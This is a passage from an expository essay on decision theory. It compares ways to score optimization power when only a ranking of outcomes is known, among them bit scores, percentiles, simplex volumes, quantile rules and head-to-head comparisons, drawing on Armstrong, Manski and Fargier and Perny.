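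The philosopher William MacAskill met the same problem when he used the Borda count as a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, when some of the theories only rank the available options. His rule scores each option by its position under each theory and weights the theories by how likely the person thinks they are. In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, he says he prefers this to other voting methods mainly because becoming more confident in a theory never makes the final ordering worse by that theory's standards. He also acknowledges that the result is extremely sensitive to how we divide up the options, and he fixes this by placing a measure over all possible options. Each option then counts in proportion to its measure, and dividing an option in two divides its measure between the parts. Critics doubt that any natural measure exists, and worry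 that the verdicts would then depend on irrelevant facts about the options.

### Adding an outcome that neither option can produce

Like dividing an outcome, adding one that neither option can lead to can change a comparison. Suppose the agent can secure X6, or take a 60% chance of X7 with X4 otherwise. By position, X6 scores 6 and the gamble scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. If we then add a ninth possible state that ranks between X6 and X7, X7 moves up to position 8, even though neither option can lead to the new state. The gamble's score rises to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, and it overtakes X6. The agent's two options haven't changed, and neither have its utilities for the states they could lead to.

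Adding a state at the top of the ranking can also reverse a comparison made in bits. A gamble with a 52% chance of X7 and a 48% chance of X4 averages 2.04 bits, slightly more than the 2 bits for X6. If we add a state better than X7 that neither option can produce, and count all nine states equally, X7 scores log₂(9/2), or 2.17 bits, X6 scores 1.58, and X4 scores 0.85. The gamble then averages 1.54 bits, less than X6. Adding a state at the bottom gives every existing state the same extra log₂(9/8) bits, so all comparisons between them stay the same.

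Using baseline probabilities in place of counts solves part of the problem, because a state that has no chance of occurring without the agent then has no effect on the scores of the others. But if the new state has a baseline probability of 1/9, the reversal in bits occurs just as before. An agent that maximises expected utility would ignore the new state in either case, because neither of its two options can produce it.

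### Percentiles as the chance of beating a target

Percentiles are better candidates for utilities than bits are, because their average has a simple meaning. An outcome's percentile is the chance that an independent draw from the baseline would be no better, so the average percentile over a lottery is the chance that the lottery's result is at least as good as such a draw. For the even chance of X4 or X7, this is (5/8 + 8/8)/2, or 81.25%.

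The average rank score is the right thing to maximise in some contests. If an agent competes with a rival whose result is drawn from the baseline distribution, and it only wants to finish level or ahead, then its utility for each outcome is the outcome's percentile.

A more general result makes percentiles look better still. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that an agent that maximises expected utility can always be described as trying to beat a random benchmark. The construction starts by rescaling the agent's utilities so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. The rescaled utility rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve, so it has the form of a cumulative distribution: we can read the utility of x as the probability that some random benchmark V is no better than x. If V is independent of the lottery, then

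expected utility of the lottery = P(the lottery's result is at least as good as V).

For Armstrong's agent, the rescaled utilities are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The benchmark is one of the states X1 to X7, each with probability 1/7. A lottery with an even chance of X4 or X7 matches or beats the benchmark with probability (4/7 + 1)/2 = 11/14, which is the lottery's original expected utility, 5.5, divided by 7.

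*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extended the result to agents that supply their own probabilities and meet the conditions of Leonard Savage's theory of choice. We cannot tell from such an agent's choices whether it is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi thought the second description would often be easier to use. For example, a company unsure what its customers will accept can ask how likely each design is to meet their requirements, without first having to understand cardinal utility.

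This construction still needs more than a ranking. We can tell whether one result matches or beats another from their order alone, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe the resulting expected utility as "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment". But the spacing between utilities comes from the benchmark's distribution. The utility gap between two outcomes equals the probability that the benchmark is better than the lower one and no better than the higher one. We had to know the agent's utilities to construct that benchmark. A percentile score replaces it with the baseline, which comes from facts about the world without the agent.

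Moving up from one outcome to the next raises the percentile by the baseline probability of the higher outcome. So the average percentile ranks all lotteries correctly if and only if, for every outcome except the worst, the baseline probability is proportional to the utility gap just below it. Armstrong's example meets this condition because all the gaps are 1 and all the probabilities are 1/8. If X7 is worth 20, the example no longer meets it. The right benchmark would then give X7 probability 14/20 and each of X1 to X6 probability 1/20, but the baseline still gives X7 only 1/8. Getting X5 for certain has a percentile of 75%, while the baseline averages 56.25%, even though this agent slightly prefers the baseline.

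For sums of money, the baseline density has to be proportional to marginal utility. An agent that values every dollar equally needs a baseline that makes all sums equally likely. If the agent instead values the logarithm of dollars, the density at $1,000 has to be ten times the density at $10,000. More generally, Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that a risk-averse agent has a pessimistic benchmark, in which low outcomes are the most likely.

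Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest an interpretation that comes close to making an agent's benchmark its baseline. On this interpretation, the benchmark might be what the agent believes would happen if it opted out of the choice. They admit that neither this nor their other interpretations fully convince them. If the benchmark were the baseline in general, an agent's willingness to take risks would change whenever its default prospects changed. That may describe some people, but most goals don't work this way. Someone trying to save as many lives as possible shouldn't change their view of how many lives a gamble has to save just because the usual death toll has changed.

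Percentiles and bits usually err in opposite directions when a very good outcome is very rare. Suppose an untreated patient has a 1/2 chance of getting worse, a 511/1,024 chance of staying the same and a 1/1,024 chance of recovering. A risky treatment either cures the patient or makes them worse. In bits, the three outcomes score 0, 1 and 10, so the treatment needs a 10% chance of a cure to score as well as keeping the patient's condition unchanged. By position, they score 0, 1 and 2, so it needs a 50% chance. By percentile, it needs a 99.8% chance, because recovery is so rare in the baseline that it adds almost nothing to the percentile of staying the same. All three scores use the same ranking, and none of the required chances depends on how bad the patient finds their present condition or how much they would risk to be rid of it.

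Even a benchmark with the right distribution gives expected utility only if it is independent of the lottery. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target return depends on inflation. A 5% return may meet the target when inflation is low and miss it when inflation is high, so the return alone does not determine how good the result is.

The same problem arises if we measure achievement by comparing each result with what would have happened in the same circumstances. For example, bad and good weather might be equally likely on a farm where the default harvest, without the farmer's work, is X2 in bad weather and X6 in good. A farmer who gets X3 in bad weather and X7 in good beats the default every time, while one who gets X7 in bad weather and X3 in good beats it only half the time. Yet both face the same lottery, an even chance of X3 or X7, with an expected utility of 5.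 Both score 75% if we instead compare their results with an independent draw from the default harvests, as the percentile score requires.

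## Ranking the lotteries themselves, and why the best one scores infinity

Armstrong suspected that his own argument against averaging was unfair. He had left X6 at 2 bits, its score when the eight states are the only possible results. But if an agent can also achieve lotteries, X6 has to be ranked against those too, and its score might change. So he tried ranking all the lotteries together and scoring each one by its place in that ranking. Because there are infinitely many lotteries, he had to use a measure instead of counting them, which *Measuring Optimization Power* allows.

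The space of all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes is the *lottery simplex*. Armstrong put a uniform measure on it, so that regions of equal volume have equal weight, because the eight states were equally likely to begin with. The score of a lottery L is then

score(L) = −log₂ (share of the simplex with expected utility at least as high as L's).

### A triangle of lotteries

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have utilities 0, 3 and 4, as in the small counterexample to averaging. The simplex is then a triangle, and each corner stands for one outcome with certainty. A point on a side is a gamble between the two outcomes at its ends, and a point in the interior gives all three some chance. The centre is the baseline, which gives each outcome a chance of 1/3.

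Lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and these lines are parallel. The line for an expected utility of 3 runs from corner B to the point on side AC that represents a 75% chance of C, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. The lotteries at least as good as B fill the smaller triangle between B, C and that point. Its base is a quarter of AC and its height is the same as the full triangle's, so it covers a quarter of the area, and B scores 2 bits.

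An even chance of A or C has an expected utility of 2. The lotteries with that expected utility form a line that meets AC halfway along and AB two thirds of the way from A to B. The worse lotteries fill the corner at A, which covers 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the triangle. The other two thirds are at least as good as the gamble, so it scores 0.585 bits. Measuring areas ranks B above this gamble, as expected utility does, whereas the averaging rule ranked it above B.

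The lines depend on the utilities, though. If B is worth 1 instead of 3, the line through B meets AC at a 25% chance of C. Three quarters of the triangle is then at least as good as B, so B's score falls to 0.415 bits, even though the agent still ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

### The volume formula

With eight outcomes, the simplex has seven dimensions, and the lines become flat six-dimensional slices. For n outcomes with distinct utilities u₁ to uₙ, the share of lotteries with an expected utility of at least t is

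share(t) = Σ (uᵢ − t)ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (uᵢ − uⱼ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes with utility above t, and the product runs over all the other outcomes j.

The formula is easiest to understand when only the best outcome is better than t. The lotteries at least as good as t then fill a corner of the simplex around that outcome. Along the edge from the best outcome to outcome j, expected utility falls steadily from uₙ to uⱼ and reaches t after a fraction (uₙ − t)/(uₙ − uⱼ) of the edge. The corner is itself a simplex, and its share of the volume is the product of these fractions over all n − 1 edges. This product is the formula's only term in this case.

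If the second-best outcome is also better than t, its fraction exceeds 1, and the small simplex sticks out beyond the large one. The formula's negative second term removes the part that sticks out. Each further outcome better than t adds another correction, with alternating signs. For the even chance of A or C, the formula gives 2²/(4 × 1) − 1²/(3 × 1) = 2/3, which matches the area we found from the triangle.

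Lasserre (2014), in *Volume of slices and sections of the simplex in closed form*, traces the result to Curry and Schoenberg, who found it while constructing splines, smooth curves pieced together from polynomials. Lasserre proves it more directly by taking the Laplace transform of the volume as a function of t. This leads to the integral of an exponential over the simplex, which has a known value. Transforming that value back term by term gives the formula.

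Financial researchers use the same geometry to compare portfolios. A portfolio divides a sum of money among n assets, so its weights are non-negative and add up to 1, like the probabilities in a lottery. Its return is the weighted average of the assets' returns, just as expected utility is the weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. *The cross-sectional distribution of portfolio returns and applications* (Calès, Chalkis and Emiris, 2021) scores a portfolio by the percentage of all possible portfolios that it outperforms. In a market with three assets that return 0%, 1% and 1.5%, a portfolio that returns 0.866% outperforms half of them, since the formula gives the share of worse portfolios as 0.866²/(1 × 1.5) = 0.5.

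The formula divides by zero when two assets have equal returns. The share is still well defined, but computing it requires a corrected formula or another method. Rounding errors also limit the formula to about 20 assets. Calès and colleagues recommend Varsi's 1973 algorithm, which avoids both problems and takes about four milliseconds for a thousand assets.

### Scores for the eight states

In Armstrong's example, the product in the denominator is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 for X7, −720 for X6 and 240 for X5. For X4, the formula gives

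share(4) = 3⁷/5,040 − 2⁷/720 + 1⁷/240 = 1,312/5,040,

or about 26%, which is 1.9 bits. The other scores follow in the same way.

| Result | Expected utility | Share at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X4 | 4 | 26% | 1.9 |
| X5 | 5 | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Even chance of X4 or X7 | 5.5 | 0.34% | 8.2 |
| X6 | 6 | 1/5,040 | 12.3 |
| 99% X7, 1% X0 | 6.93 | 1.6 in a trillion | 39.2 |
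| X7 | 7 | 0 | Infinite |

X6 scores far more than its original 2 bits because a random lottery rarely comes close to it. To draw a lottery uniformly, we can cut a stick of length 1 at seven independent random points and use the lengths of the eight pieces as the probabilities of X7, X6 and so on down to X0. The distances from the start of the stick to the cuts, in order, are the chances of getting X7, at least X6, at least X5, and so on. Since the utilities rise in steps of 1, the lottery's expected utility is the sum of these seven distances, which is usually near 3.5 and reaches 6 only once in 5,040 draws.

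Calès and colleagues prove a general version of this for portfolios. The average return over all portfolios equals the average return of the assets, but the variance is smaller by a factor of n + 1, where n is the number of assets. In the eight-state example, the standard deviation falls from 2.29 for the states to 0.76 for the lotteries. Dividing the world into more states brings the lotteries even closer to the average. With a hundred equally spaced states from 0 to 7, the standard deviation of the lotteries is only 0.2, and a state worth 4 scores about 7 bits instead of 1.9. Yudkowsky's original score for that state would barely change, because about 43% of the hundred states are at least as good, compared with 50% of the eight.

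### What agreement with expected utility costs

The higher a lottery's expected utility, the smaller the share of the simplex that is at least as good, so the new score ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does. It passes the test that Armstrong used against averaging. If X7 is worth ten trillion and the other utilities stay the same, an even chance of X4 or X7 scores about 7 bits, while X6 scores almost nothing. If we then raise X6 to ten trillion minus one, X6 scores about 259 bits and the gamble scores 4. The scores also don't depend on where we put the zero of utility or how large we make the unit. Calès and colleagues show that portfolio scores likewise stay the same if we add the same constant to every asset's return or multiply every return by the same positive factor.

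We get this agreement because we used the agent's utilities to decide which lotteries count as at least as good. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* gives an example of two agents that an ordering of states can't compare. A bold agent has an even chance of the best or the third-best state, and a cautious one has a 99% chance of the second-best state and a 1% chance of the fourth-best. Their expected utilities in the example are 6 and 5.98, so the bold agent scores 12.3 bits and the cautious one 12.1. If the best state were worth 6.9 instead of 7, the order of the states would be the same, but the bold agent's expected utility would be 5.95 and the cautious agent would score higher.

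We could still call this a rank score, since we can compute it from the agent's preferences between lotteries without using any utilities. We could even use it for an agent that violates independence, although the agent's lines of equal preference might be curved and the volume formula would not apply. But a ranking of every lottery contains at least as much information as a utility function, while Yudkowsky's score requires only the order of the eight states.

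### Infinite scores and almost infinite ones

X7 scores infinity because no other lottery is as good. The set of lotteries at least as good as X7 is a single point, the corner X7, which has no volume. That set's share of all lotteries is therefore zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

One reader replied that an infinite score for X7 isn't strange, because nobody achieves certainty in the real world. That would be a good answer if the infinity were confined to X7, but Armstrong had already pointed out that scores are arbitrarily high in the region around it. Between X6 and X7, the volume formula has only one term, so the score is

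12.3 + 7 × log₂ (1/(7 − t)).

Each halving of the shortfall, 7 − t, adds 7 bits. With n outcomes and a single best one, each halving adds n − 1 bits once the shortfall is small enough.

So the reply removes the infinite score but leaves scores without an upper limit. An agent that gets X7 except for one failure in about 41,000, when it gets X0, scores 100 bits. The score still measures rarity correctly, since these lotteries are improbable under the uniform measure, but it mostly rewards the last increments of reliability. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of X7, with X0 otherwise, raises expected utility by 0.063 and the score by 23 bits. Going from the baseline to X6 raises expected utility by 2.5 but the score by only 11.3 bits.

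This also makes the scores of very reliable agents hard to establish, because computing them requires the probability of rare failures, and a tenfold error in a small failure rate changes the score by 23 bits. The volumes are also hard to check by simulation. *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (Calès, Chalkis and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many random points we need to estimate a small share of a simplex. To be about 95% sure of an error of at most 10%, we would need 4 million random lotteries for X6 and 400 trillion for the lottery with a 99% chance of X7.

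X7 scores infinity because the measure is spread continuously over the simplex. If we put all the weight on the corners, 1/8 each, X7 scores 3 bits again. But then every lottery with an expected utility above 6 also scores 3 bits, because X7 is the only corner at least as good. Under any measure, X7 gets a finite score only if it has positive weight, and the example gives us no basis for choosing that weight relative to the lotteries around it.

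### Averaging the new scores

Including lotteries in the ranking makes the averaging rule fail worse, though Armstrong had hoped it would fix the rule. He considered a lottery that gives X7 with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and X0 otherwise. Since X7 scores infinity, the lottery's average score is also infinite, so it outscores X6. Yet almost every lottery in the simplex is better than this one. With the original scores, a gamble between X7 and X0 outscored X6 only if the chance of X7 was more than two-thirds, but now any nonzero chance is enough.

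The point about certainty helps a little here. If the agent can get only a 99% chance of X7, with X0 otherwise, that lottery scores 39.2 bits, and a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of it adds almost nothing to an average. But a one-in-three chance of the lottery, with X0 otherwise, still averages 13.1 bits, more than the 12.3 bits for X6. This compound gamble has an expected utility of only 2.31, well below the baseline's 3.5, and gets 0.09 bits when we score it directly by its place in the simplex. So the averaging rule goes badly wrong even if nothing is certain, though Armstrong's extreme example needs more reliability than any real agent could have.

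The same reader also argued that nobody should expect averaging to work on a simplex. A lottery is already one of the points in the ranking, so we can score it directly from its expected utility, and drawing the simplex shows that volumes don't combine by averaging. This argument is correct and fully answers the charge that the score is inconsistent. An even chance of X4 or X7 scores 8.2 bits because its expected utility is 5.5, and the infinite score of X7 isn't used in the calculation.

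Armstrong's result still limits what we can do with the scores. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between X4, which scores 1.9 bits, and X6, which scores 12.3. Their utilities average 5, so the coin toss scores 5.4 bits, the same as X5, rather than 7.1, the average of the two scores. If we know only the scores, we have to convert them back into utilities, average those, and convert the result into bits. The reader accepted that the method needs utilities as well as a preference ordering.

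Averaging can never underrate a gamble here, because the score rises at an increasing rate as expected utility grows. Averaging percentages, the scores that financial researchers use, does underrate gambles near the top, as it did with percentiles of the eight states. X7 would score 100% and X6 99.98%, so no score would be infinite. But a gamble between X7 and X0 would need more than a 99.98% chance of X7 to beat X6, even though the agent needs only about 86% to prefer the gamble.

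### Is a lottery an outcome?

Armstrong also had an objection that doesn't depend on how we combine scores. On the Bayesian view, probabilities describe someone's uncertainty about what will happen. An even chance of X4 or X7 means one of those two states will occur and we don't know which. It isn't a ninth state of the world, so it shouldn't be on a list of possible outcomes beside X4 and X7.

Another reader took the opposite view, that if we let lotteries into the problem, the space over which we do the calculation should include every one of them. Decision theory gives this some support, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also starts from preferences between lotteries. But their theorem only requires an agent to compare lotteries, while Armstrong's score also requires a probability measure over them, which adds a second layer of uncertainty.

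If we draw a lottery uniformly from the simplex and then play it, each of the eight states has a 1/8 chance of occurring, as in the baseline, so the second layer doesn't change what we expect to happen. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats this kind of double uncertainty in the usual way, by averaging the two layers into a single distribution over states. That averaging removes any difference between Armstrong's uniform measure and the original baseline, yet X7 scores infinity under Armstrong's measure and 3 bits under the baseline.

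A lottery's score can also change when an observer learns something, even if the agent does nothing more. Suppose a machine is already set to produce either X4 or X6, and the agent presses its start button. An observer who considers the two settings equally likely gives the agent 5.4 bits. If the observer then looks at the setting, the score becomes either 1.9 or 12.3 bits, an average of 7.1. So the observer can predict that looking will raise the agent's score by 1.7 bits on average. Expected utility, by contrast, is 5 before the observer looks and still averages 5 afterwards, when it is either 4 or 6.

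This objection does not apply to portfolios. A manager can split a fund evenly between two companies, which differs from tossing a coin to decide which company gets all the money. When Calès and colleagues compare a manager's portfolio with all possible portfolios, they are comparing it with alternatives the manager could have chosen. The points in Armstrong's simplex need not be available to the agent. An agent may have one action that leads to X4 and another that leads to X7, but none that leads to a 37% chance of X2 and a 63% chance of X5. For this reason, a later proposal ranks only the lotteries that the agent can bring about.

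## Rules that use only the ordering: dominance, quantiles and head-to-head odds

Armstrong's ranking of lotteries depends on the agent's utilities. Without them, we can still compare two lotteries by their probabilities and the ranking of their outcomes. Economists and computer scientists have studied several rules that do this, and nearly all of them violate at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

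The most cautious rule ranks one lottery above another only if the first stochastically dominates the second, and otherwise leaves them uncompared. This rule satisfies transitivity and independence, and it never contradicts an agent with the given ranking. But it isn't complete, and in the eight-state example it leaves most results without a score. Of the eight certain states, it can compare only X7, which dominates the baseline, and X0, which the baseline dominates. An agent that secures X6 gets no credit over one that does nothing, because doing nothing carries a one-in-eight chance of X7. The rule can't compare three quarters of all lotteries with the baseline, the same share as for two lotteries drawn at random.

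### Judging a lottery by its median

We can compare any two lotteries by representing each with a single outcome. We list a lottery's outcomes from worst to best and add up their probabilities until the total reaches a fixed level, such as 50%. The outcome where this happens is the lottery's *quantile* at that level, and the 50% quantile is the median. Under a quantile rule, the better lottery is the one whose quantile ranks higher.

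The economist Charles Manski proposed this rule while looking for models of choice that make the same predictions for every utility function that ranks outcomes in the same order. Manski showed in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986; journal article 1988) that quantile rules have this property. They also avoid the disagreements that averaging produces. Averaging bits, positions, percentiles or reciprocals led to different choices between X6 and an even chance of X4 or X7. With medians, all four scores lead to the same choice, because the median score is always the score of the median outcome.

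A quantile rule ignores everything except the outcome at the chosen level. Suppose an agent can have X5 for certain or a gamble with a 51% chance of X6 and a 49% chance of X0. The gamble's median is X6, so the median rule prefers it, even if X6 is barely better than X5 and X0 is a catastrophe. If X0 through X7 have utilities 0 through 7, the gamble's expected utility is 3.06, compared with 5 for the certain X5.

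Now suppose that whichever option the agent picks has a 10% chance of being replaced by X0. The gamble's chance of X6 falls to 45.9%, so its median drops to X0. The other option still has a 90% chance of X5, so its median stays at X5 and the rule now ranks it higher. Mixing both options with the same third lottery has reversed their ranking, which violates independence.

The reversal also makes the agent change its mind. Before the 10% danger has passed, it plans to take X5, but afterwards it prefers the gamble. Someone scoring the agent's choice by medians would reach opposite verdicts depending on whether the scoring started before or after the danger had passed.

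Manski pointed out a related difficulty, that quantiles don't combine over the stages of a compound lottery. Suppose the agent has a 51% chance of receiving the gamble above and otherwise gets X0. The gamble's median is X6, so replacing the gamble with its median gives the compound lottery a median of X6 too. But the overall chance of X6 is only 26%, so the true median is X0.

A quantile rule can rank two options equally even when one dominates the other. Getting X5 for certain dominates a gamble with a 60% chance of X5 and a 40% chance of X0, but both have a median of X5, so the median rule ties them. Manski proposes breaking such ties with further quantiles. The 10% quantile is X5 for the certain option and X0 for the gamble.

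The agent still has to choose one number, the quantile level. In Altair's example, the first lottery gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the second gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Quantiles up to the 40% level favour the first lottery, and higher ones favour the second. Manski interprets the level as an attitude to risk, since agents with higher levels are more willing to accept a chance of a worse outcome for a chance of a better one.

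This number replaces the six that the calibration procedure found for the eight-state example. A median agent treats a gamble between X7 and X0 as X7 if the chance of X7 is above 50%, and as X0 otherwise. It therefore needs the same odds to give up X1 for the gamble as it does to give up X6. Two agents with the same ranking and quantile must be willing to take the same risks for any outcome.

Manski's second rule maximizes the chance of doing better than a fixed threshold outcome. As Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951, this is the same as maximizing expected utility with a utility of 1 for outcomes above the threshold and 0 for all others, so the rule satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If the threshold is X4, the agent is indifferent between X5 and X7, and prefers a certain X5 to a 99% chance of X7 and a 1% chance of X4. These preferences are right for a goal that an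 agent either meets or misses, but most goals can be met to different degrees.

### Why the choice comes down to quantiles

Every rule that values lotteries using only the order of the outcomes has these problems. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, showed that quantiles are the only rules that meet three conditions. Relabelling the outcomes without changing their order must relabel the lottery's value in the same way, a dominating lottery must never get a lower value, and the rule must satisfy a technical continuity condition. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, proved the same result using only the relabelling condition, which they extended to include continuous relabellings that merge neighbouring outcomes.

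We can see why for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Suppose a rule values an even chance of 4 or 7 at 5.5. If we stretch the scale so that 5.5 becomes 6 while 4 and 7 stay where they are, the condition requires the value to move to 6. But the lottery hasn't changed, so its value can't change either. The value must therefore be 4 or 7. Which one depends only on their probabilities, because a relabelling can turn this pair into any other pair.

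If there are more outcomes, we can merge those up to some point into one outcome and those above it into another. Whether the lottery's value lies above that point then depends only on the chance of exceeding the point. Merging also shows that raising this chance can never lower the value. So the value lies above a point when the chance of exceeding that point passes a fixed level, which is the same for every point, and this makes the value a quantile.

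Fadina and colleagues also found a reason to favour the median. For distributions without gaps, it is the only rule that respects relabellings that reverse the order as well as those that preserve it. Two agents with exactly opposite preferences would then choose the same outcome to represent a lottery, but it is hard to see why an agent with a goal should care about this symmetry.

One compromise would be to vary the level, for example by demanding more safety when the possible outcomes are very bad. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) examines rules in which the required probability depends on the outcome. Under mild conditions, such a rule respects only the relabellings that leave this dependence unchanged. In one example, the required probability repeats at regular intervals, and the only permitted relabellings are shifts by whole numbers. Varying the level therefore requires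 information about the scale that fixed-level quantiles do not need.

Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010) derives quantile rules from an agent's choices, as Savage did for expected utility. The central condition is that every uncertain option has a pivotal event, such as "it rains", whose outcome represents the whole option. Changing the outcomes of other events makes no difference as long as they stay on the same side of the pivotal outcome. With four further conditions, this implies that the agent ranks options by a quantile at a unique level between 0 and 1. At level 0 the agent considers only the worst possible outcome and so, Rostek remarks, would never invest or drive a car. At level 1 it considers only the best possible outcome.

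Rostek recommends quantiles for outcomes such as careers or letter grades, where any numbers we assign would be arbitrary, and warns against using them when the spread of outcomes matters. Most changes in probability also leave a given quantile unchanged. An agent that ranks options by their median outcome is indifferent between a 20% and a 30% chance of X7, with X0 otherwise. If we scored a medical treatment by its median result, raising the chance of a cure from 1% to 49% would not change its score, but raising it from 49% to 51% would move the score from "not cured" to "cured".

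Later work has extended the idea to choices over time and to public policy. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists robustness and the separation of tastes from beliefs among the advantages of quantile preferences, but notes that quantiles don't combine over stages as averages do. Manski and Mullahy, in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Health Policy?*, apply the approach to social planning. Gilbert, Weng and Xu cite Amazon, which optimizes the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services. A company that wants nearly every customer to get good service has a reason to choose a high quantile, but an ordering of outcomes gives an agent no reason to choose any particular quantile.

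### Which lottery is more likely to do better?

Another rule prefers the lottery that is more likely to produce the better outcome. Its preferences can form a cycle, although it sounds like common sense and doesn't require choosing a quantile level. Suppose the higher roll is better and there are three three-sided dice: red has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, blue has 1, 6 and 8, and green has 3, 5 and 7. The rule prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red.

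| Match | Winning combinations | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 2 and 4 beat 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5/9 |
| Blue against green | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5/9 |
| Green against red | 3 beats 2; 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

The head-to-head rule prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red. No way of scoring the dice can match these preferences, because red would need a higher score than itself. If the numbers on the dice are utilities, each die averages 5 and an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between them. If the 9 has a utility of 10 instead, red has the highest expected utility, but the rule's preferences don't change because the numbers are still in the same order.

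This rule also violates independence when the lotteries are drawn separately. The gamble with a 51% chance of X6 beats a certain X5 51% of the time. If each option separately has a 10% chance of turning into X0, the gamble wins 45.9% of the time and loses 48.7%, so the preference reverses. If a single event with a 10% chance turns both options into X0 at once, the gamble wins 45.9% of the time and loses 44.1%, so the preference doesn't change.

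Comparing options under shared circumstances therefore removes one problem, but the comparisons can still form circles. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 1999) gives an example with three equally likely circumstances. If these are kinds of weather, the three plans might lead to the following states.

| Plan | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
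|---|---|---|---|
| F | X7 | X6 | X5 |
| G | X6 | X5 | X7 |
| H | X5 | X7 | X6 |

F does better than G in rain and cloud, G does better than H in rain and sun, and H does better than F in cloud and sun. Each plan beats the next in this cycle with probability 2/3, although all three lead to the same lottery. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer F to G, G to H and H to F. Here, the kinds of weather take the place of voters.

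### What qualitative decision theory proves

Fargier and Perny worked in qualitative decision theory, a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to do without numerical utilities and often without numerical probabilities. They studied the requirement that a preference between two plans depend only on which plan does better in each circumstance. Given some basic conditions, the only rules that meet this requirement compare how likely each plan is to do at least as well as the other. Anyone who accepts the requirement and measures likelihood with ordinary probabilities must accept the circular preferences among F, G and H.

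We can rule out such circles only if one circumstance is more likely than all the others together, and the same holds among the remaining circumstances for as long as at least three remain. Neither eight equally likely circumstances nor the roll of a fair die meets this condition. If no circumstance has a probability above one half, we can divide the circumstances into three groups, none of which has a probability above one half. Assigning X7, X6 and X5 to the groups in rotation, as in the weather example, then makes the preferences intransitive.

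Dubois, Fargier and Perny showed in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* that transitivity instead requires the agent to rank events by the kind of plausibility used in default reasoning, where we assume that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. With two more conditions, the agent prefers one plan to another if the most plausible circumstance in which the first does better is more plausible than any in which the second does better.

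*Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 1997) concluded that this approach either is very indecisive or leads to very risky decisions. With eight equally plausible circumstances, the rule ranks one plan above another only if it is sometimes better and never worse. If one circumstance is more plausible than the rest, a plan that gives X5 there and X0 in the other seven beats a plan that always gives X4. The longer paper *Qualitative decision theory* also found that the approach keeps many of Savage's conditions but is inconsistent with a probabilistic view of uncertainty.

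Rules that ignore likelihood altogether use even less information. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) considers agents that know only which outcomes each action might have. Under two plausible conditions, such an agent can consider only the best and worst possible outcomes. It then treats a 99% chance of X7 and a 1% chance of X7, with X0 otherwise in both cases, as equal to each other and to the baseline.

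### Altair's defence of the ordering

The simplest defence of the ordering is Altair's view that agents need utilities but optimization doesn't. On this view, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's score measures how much has happened, just as length measures an object.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair reported never having needed to put weights on the ordering. A commenter suggested basing weights on how often a system reaches each state. For example, a ball rolling down a hill might get stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. The commenter conceded that deriving a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then using it to measure that system's optimization would be somewhat circular. Altair answered that the work dealt only with deterministic systems,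 which follow a single trajectory, so the question of frequency doesn't arise.

This defence is consistent. If the laws of motion and the ball's exact starting point determine where it ends up, we have one certain outcome to rank. But if we know the starting point only roughly, we have a lottery over holes again. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, the 2024 critique, replies that most interesting environments are uncertain given what we can find out about them, so measuring optimization will require real numbers anyway. This reply is convincing for comparing designs before running them, but less so for describing a run that has already happened, because we can then see which hole the ball is in.

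The critique's example of a bold agent and a cautious one depends on the particular odds. The bold agent has an even chance of the best or the third-best state, and the cautious agent reaches the second-best state 99% of the time, so neither lottery dominates. If the cautious agent instead had an even chance of the second-best or the fourth-best state, the bold agent's lottery would dominate, and the ordering would be enough to rank them. With the original odds, the median and head-to-head rules give opposite rankings, because the cautious agent has the higher median but the bold agent does better in 50.5% of independent comparisons. If the bold agent's chance of the best state were 51% instead of 50%, it would have the higher median too.

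### Scoring a trajectory

Removing chance doesn't remove the problem if we care about more than one moment. Suppose two deterministic agents pass through the following states.

| Agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | X4 | X4 | X4 | X4 | X4 |
| Erratic | X0 | X6 | X6 | X6 | X1 |

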